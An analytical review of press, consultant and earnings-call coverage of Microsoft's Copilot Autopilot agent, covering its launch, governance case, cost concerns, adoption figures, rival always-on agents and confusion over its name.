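Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, is the most prominent person to describe using Autopilot. Shelton (2026), in *Meter Made*, recounts Althoff's demonstration in the Ignite keynote. Althoff had used Copilot to prepare a talk for a retail conference, including research, slides, a customer tracker and a 3D demo, and had then set up an Autopilot to keep it all current. He said this took two hours of work and about $100 in AI charges. Shelton's account ends with the set-up, so it doesn't show how well the agent kept the material up to date.

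Outsiders have written only about Scout, Autopilot's desktop predecessor. In an early look at the June preview, TestingCatalog described a familiar chat screen with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Users could also give the agent a personality, but TestingCatalog found its automations more substantial. That judgement probably applies to Autopilot too. Users start by choosing a look and a name, but Autopilot's value depends on how well it handles goals and routines.

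Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that a broad release of Autopilot would depend on how private testers rated it. Less than two months later, Microsoft opened the agent to Frontier customers. The ratings were presumably good enough for that step, but Microsoft has not published them.

### Launch-day reports

Fortune's Herrera spoke to Annie Pearl, Microsoft's corporate vice president of Copilot, who described a "digital worker or personal agent" that automates tasks. Herrera lists jobs for Autopilot, such as tracking deadlines, reminding colleagues of commitments and contacting partners, but does not assess how well it does them. This was reasonable because hardly anyone outside Microsoft could have checked.

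Other launch-day writers judged the Copilot app as a whole rather than Autopilot itself. Rubino (2026), in *Microsoft just rethought its entire AI strategy*, called the new Copilot a "strategic reset" and more than a redesigned screen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft says the 'new Copilot' promises to help you achieve everything*, wrote that Microsoft was turning Copilot into "a persistent workplace agent", a phrase that fits Autopilot better than Chat.

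TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* says in its subtitle that Autopilot works "without human input", which suggests a more independent agent than Microsoft has shown. In Microsoft's demonstrations, the agent asks before it submits an expense claim and queues its draft replies for the user to edit.

### The case for an agent inside Microsoft 365

Quickenden makes the fullest case for Autopilot. Developers of other powerful agents build the agent first, then work out how to connect and secure it inside a company. Microsoft instead built Autopilot around accounts, permissions and administrative tools that many companies already use. Quickenden expects this to be a significant advantage for organisations that have invested heavily in Microsoft software and security products, and predicts that corporate IT departments will have few problems with Autopilot.

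Quickenden watched the Ignite demonstration but does not report using the agent, so this is an argument about its design. It is plausible because a company that already manages its staff's accounts through Microsoft can add an agent to the same system, whereas an outside agent may need a new contract, a security review and access to the company's mail.

Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft licensing, similarly concluded after the keynote that Microsoft's wider platform appeared to be a working system for running and managing AI at scale, with agents under the same controls as people. In March, Shelton had predicted that the companies that control the environment in which models run might win in AI, even if their own models were not the most advanced. The keynote seemed to confirm this, though companies use keynotes to show their products at their best.

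Autopilot's security advantage may not last, because Microsoft offers some of the same protection to its rivals. Its Agent 365 register already includes agents from Anthropic and Google. Nadella told investors in October that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Meta's Muse were adopting Microsoft Execution Containers, which limit what an agent can do on a computer (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A company that can govern other firms' agents through Microsoft's tools has less reason to choose Autopilot for security. Autopilot would still have its close connection to Outlook, Teams and the user's files.

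Consultants also have an interest in the product's success. On launch day, Quickenden called the new Copilot "far far more than a new brand", in a post whose summary lists new opportunities in managed services, governance and cost management, all work that consultants sell. Two weeks before Frontier customers began to receive the agent, *Are you excited about Microsoft Autopilot?* (Doy, 2026) discussed how organisations could prepare for it. Such advice can be useful, but it assumes the product will be worth preparing for.

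### Doubts about the product

TechSpot calls Autopilot "a rebrand of Scout" and asks whether Home, Code and Autopilot will join Microsoft's "growing trail of shelved AI initiatives". Its examples include the Copilot+ PC label for computers designed to run AI, which Microsoft dropped after consumers showed little interest. TechSpot also compares the new app with Project Aion, an experimental operating system built around Copilot that Microsoft may have abandoned.

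Calling Autopilot a rebrand is only partly fair, because its move to the cloud was a real change. The name may also be older than Scout's public launch. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Microsoft used the name Autopilot internally for a planned part of the super app, and said it had first reported on these plans in May. Scout launched in June as the first of a category called Autopilots, so Scout may have been the temporary name.

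The worry that Microsoft will drop Autopilot is harder to dismiss. Microsoft cut several Copilot features in August, and Andreou, who leads Copilot, had told staff in a memo that the product must "earn the right to exist" by producing measurable results for businesses. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* quotes the memo, which named Podcasts and an experimental section called Copilot Labs as the first features to go. Autopilot will presumably face the same test, so a customer that hands it a long project risks Microsoft dropping it before the project is finished.

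IDM, an information management magazine, cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will restrict or retire autonomous agents after incidents reveal gaps in governance. The forecast covers agents from every supplier, and IDM published it before Microsoft had described most of Autopilot's controls. It is still a reason to doubt that early enthusiasm will lead to lasting use.

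Shelton's main reservation is the cost. If one in ten people at a company with 6,000 Copilot users ran up Althoff's $100 every week, the usage charges would come to $3.12 million a year, against $2.16 million for all the licences. But the $100 seems to have paid mostly for one-off research, documents and code, so Shelton's estimate is a warning about agents in general. An Autopilot that kept updating the material for weeks would add to the cost. Shelton advises companies to budget for usage before they sign, not to avoid the platform.

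### Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the press read the launch as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) also describes it as a new push to get more people to use Copilot. Foley emphasises the defensive motive, and Herrera combines the two readings. Nadella wants to sell more subscriptions and to keep AI companies from displacing the office software that earns Microsoft much of its money.

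Autopilot fits the defensive reading well because an agent that has spent two months learning a worker's projects and colleagues is harder to replace than a chatbot. This argument doesn't appear in the press reports about Autopilot, and it holds only if the agent's memory proves useful.

The phrase "taking on" also leaves out part of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has invested in both companies, and Copilot runs on their models. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain from its stake in Anthropic. In October an analyst put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's quarterly revenue at 11%. Microsoft can therefore make money when a customer chooses one of these rivals, though it would lose its direct connection to the user.

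Herrera also sees a retreat from consumers. After several years of trying to win both markets, Microsoft had, in Herrera's words, "returned to basics" and aimed its most capable technology at businesses. Microsoft has announced Autopilot only for work accounts, which supports this view. But the retreat is incomplete, since the app has a free version, Code is due to reach some home subscribers through a test programme, and Herrera expects individuals as well as companies to pay by usage for the most autonomous features.

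### How many Office customers pay for Copilot

Autopilot requires a Copilot licence, so its market depends on how many people have one. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*, reported on 7 July that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot. IDM traces the figure to Andreou's leaked memo and says it counts seats, or individual user licences. Microsoft 365 has 450 million commercial seats. According to the memo, only 20% to 30% of those who had paid for Copilot used it in a given week.

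These percentages imply at most about 20 million paid seats and four to six million weekly users. On 29 July, Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats, about 6.7% of the 450 million. Both figures may be right for their dates, because Microsoft added more than twice as many seats in the spring quarter as in the quarter before, and the memo may have used older data.

The usage figures are harder to reconcile. In July Nadella said Copilot's average weekly engagement was on a par with that of Outlook and Teams, which most office workers open every day. He didn't define engagement, and the average may cover only people who already use Copilot. In October he reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. But Millward (2026) points out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft gave no new total for users. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate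 how many people this growth represents.

IDM claims that the leaked figures triggered Microsoft's overhaul of Copilot, but Fortune was already reporting on the super app in May, and the memo didn't leak until July. Low use could well have been one reason for the overhaul, though, since Microsoft knew its own figures before they leaked.

Low weekly use of Copilot could count for or against Autopilot. People who seldom open Copilot may have little interest in a more expensive part of it, but some of them may just forget to ask it for help, and an agent that works without prompts would suit them. Microsoft could test this by publishing how many infrequent Copilot users keep an Autopilot running after the first month.

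### Investors and large customers

On the October call, Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel asked whether office workers using Microsoft 365 would take up usage-based AI as quickly as programmers on GitHub had, or whether Microsoft would have to work harder to persuade them. Charging by usage on GitHub had brought in a lot of new revenue. Nadella expected faster growth in coding, where people are used to paying this way. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, also expected slower progress outside coding but saw "encouraging signs".

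Microsoft earns nothing from Autopilot beyond the licence fee unless customers accept usage charges. The number of Copilot customers using paid credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to 30 September, but from a low base, as Microsoft had begun charging for Cowork this way only that summer. The quarter also ended before Frontier customers received Autopilot, so the figure reflects the use of Cowork and other features.

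Large organisations are buying Copilot itself. Nadella mentioned Volkswagen's plan to give it to more than 330,000 employees. In July, he mentioned NHS England's plan to give it to 505,000 staff, which followed a trial in which Copilot saved an average of 43 minutes a day. These customers could later add Autopilot without buying another licence. But Nadella presented both plans as Copilot deployments, and they do not show that either organisation wants an always-on agent.

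### Rival always-on agents

Companies looking for an always-on agent in late 2026 have several alternatives to Autopilot, but no independent test seems to have compared them with it.

OpenClaw is the product most similar to Autopilot. Companies can run it on their own machines and choose among different AI models. Quickenden considers it particularly interesting for developers and organisations that want more control over their AI, and stresses that it isn't a bad product despite Autopilot's advantages. A company without the staff to secure OpenClaw would probably be better off with Autopilot, especially as OpenClaw's enterprise version was still in pilot in November.

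Quickenden's November post likens Autopilot to OpenAI's dot when describing how Autopilot keeps working towards a goal in the background. The post doesn't compare their prices, security or results, so it isn't a basis for choosing between them.

Meta's Muse is aimed at consumers, who create a personal agent for jobs such as ordering food and dealing with bank statements. Herrera reported in September that the app had already had some success. Muse competes with Autopilot more for attention than for customers, since an office worker might use Muse at home and Autopilot at work.

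In March, Anthropic's Claude Cowork was an agent that ran on the user's own computer. Spataro told Fortune (2026) that month that Microsoft's Cowork ran in the cloud and that this was "a feature, not a bug". He called Anthropic's product "a fantastic tool" but considered it limited for companies, because it had no access to their cloud data and raised security concerns when many employees used it. Three months later, Microsoft released the Scout preview as a program on the user's computer. Autopilot's move to the cloud returned Microsoft to the approach Spataro had defended. Anthropic has also launched an all-in-one app since March, so his comparison is no longer a reliable guide for buyers.

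### The name

Writers have not settled on a name for the product. Quickenden's November post crosses out "Copilot" in "Microsoft Copilot Autopilot" but then uses "Copilot Autopilot". Doy's title uses "Microsoft Autopilot", but a version of it for social media puts "Copilot" in brackets before the name. IDM uses the plural "AutoPilots" for the whole category of agents.

Microsoft caused much of the confusion by using the name "Autopilot" for several products. Baeke's instructions explain how a company can build its own autopilot, but a reader could easily mistake them for a guide to the agent in the Copilot app. Windows Autopilot also shares the name, so an administrator who searches for help with "Microsoft Autopilot" may have to check which of the three products a page is about.
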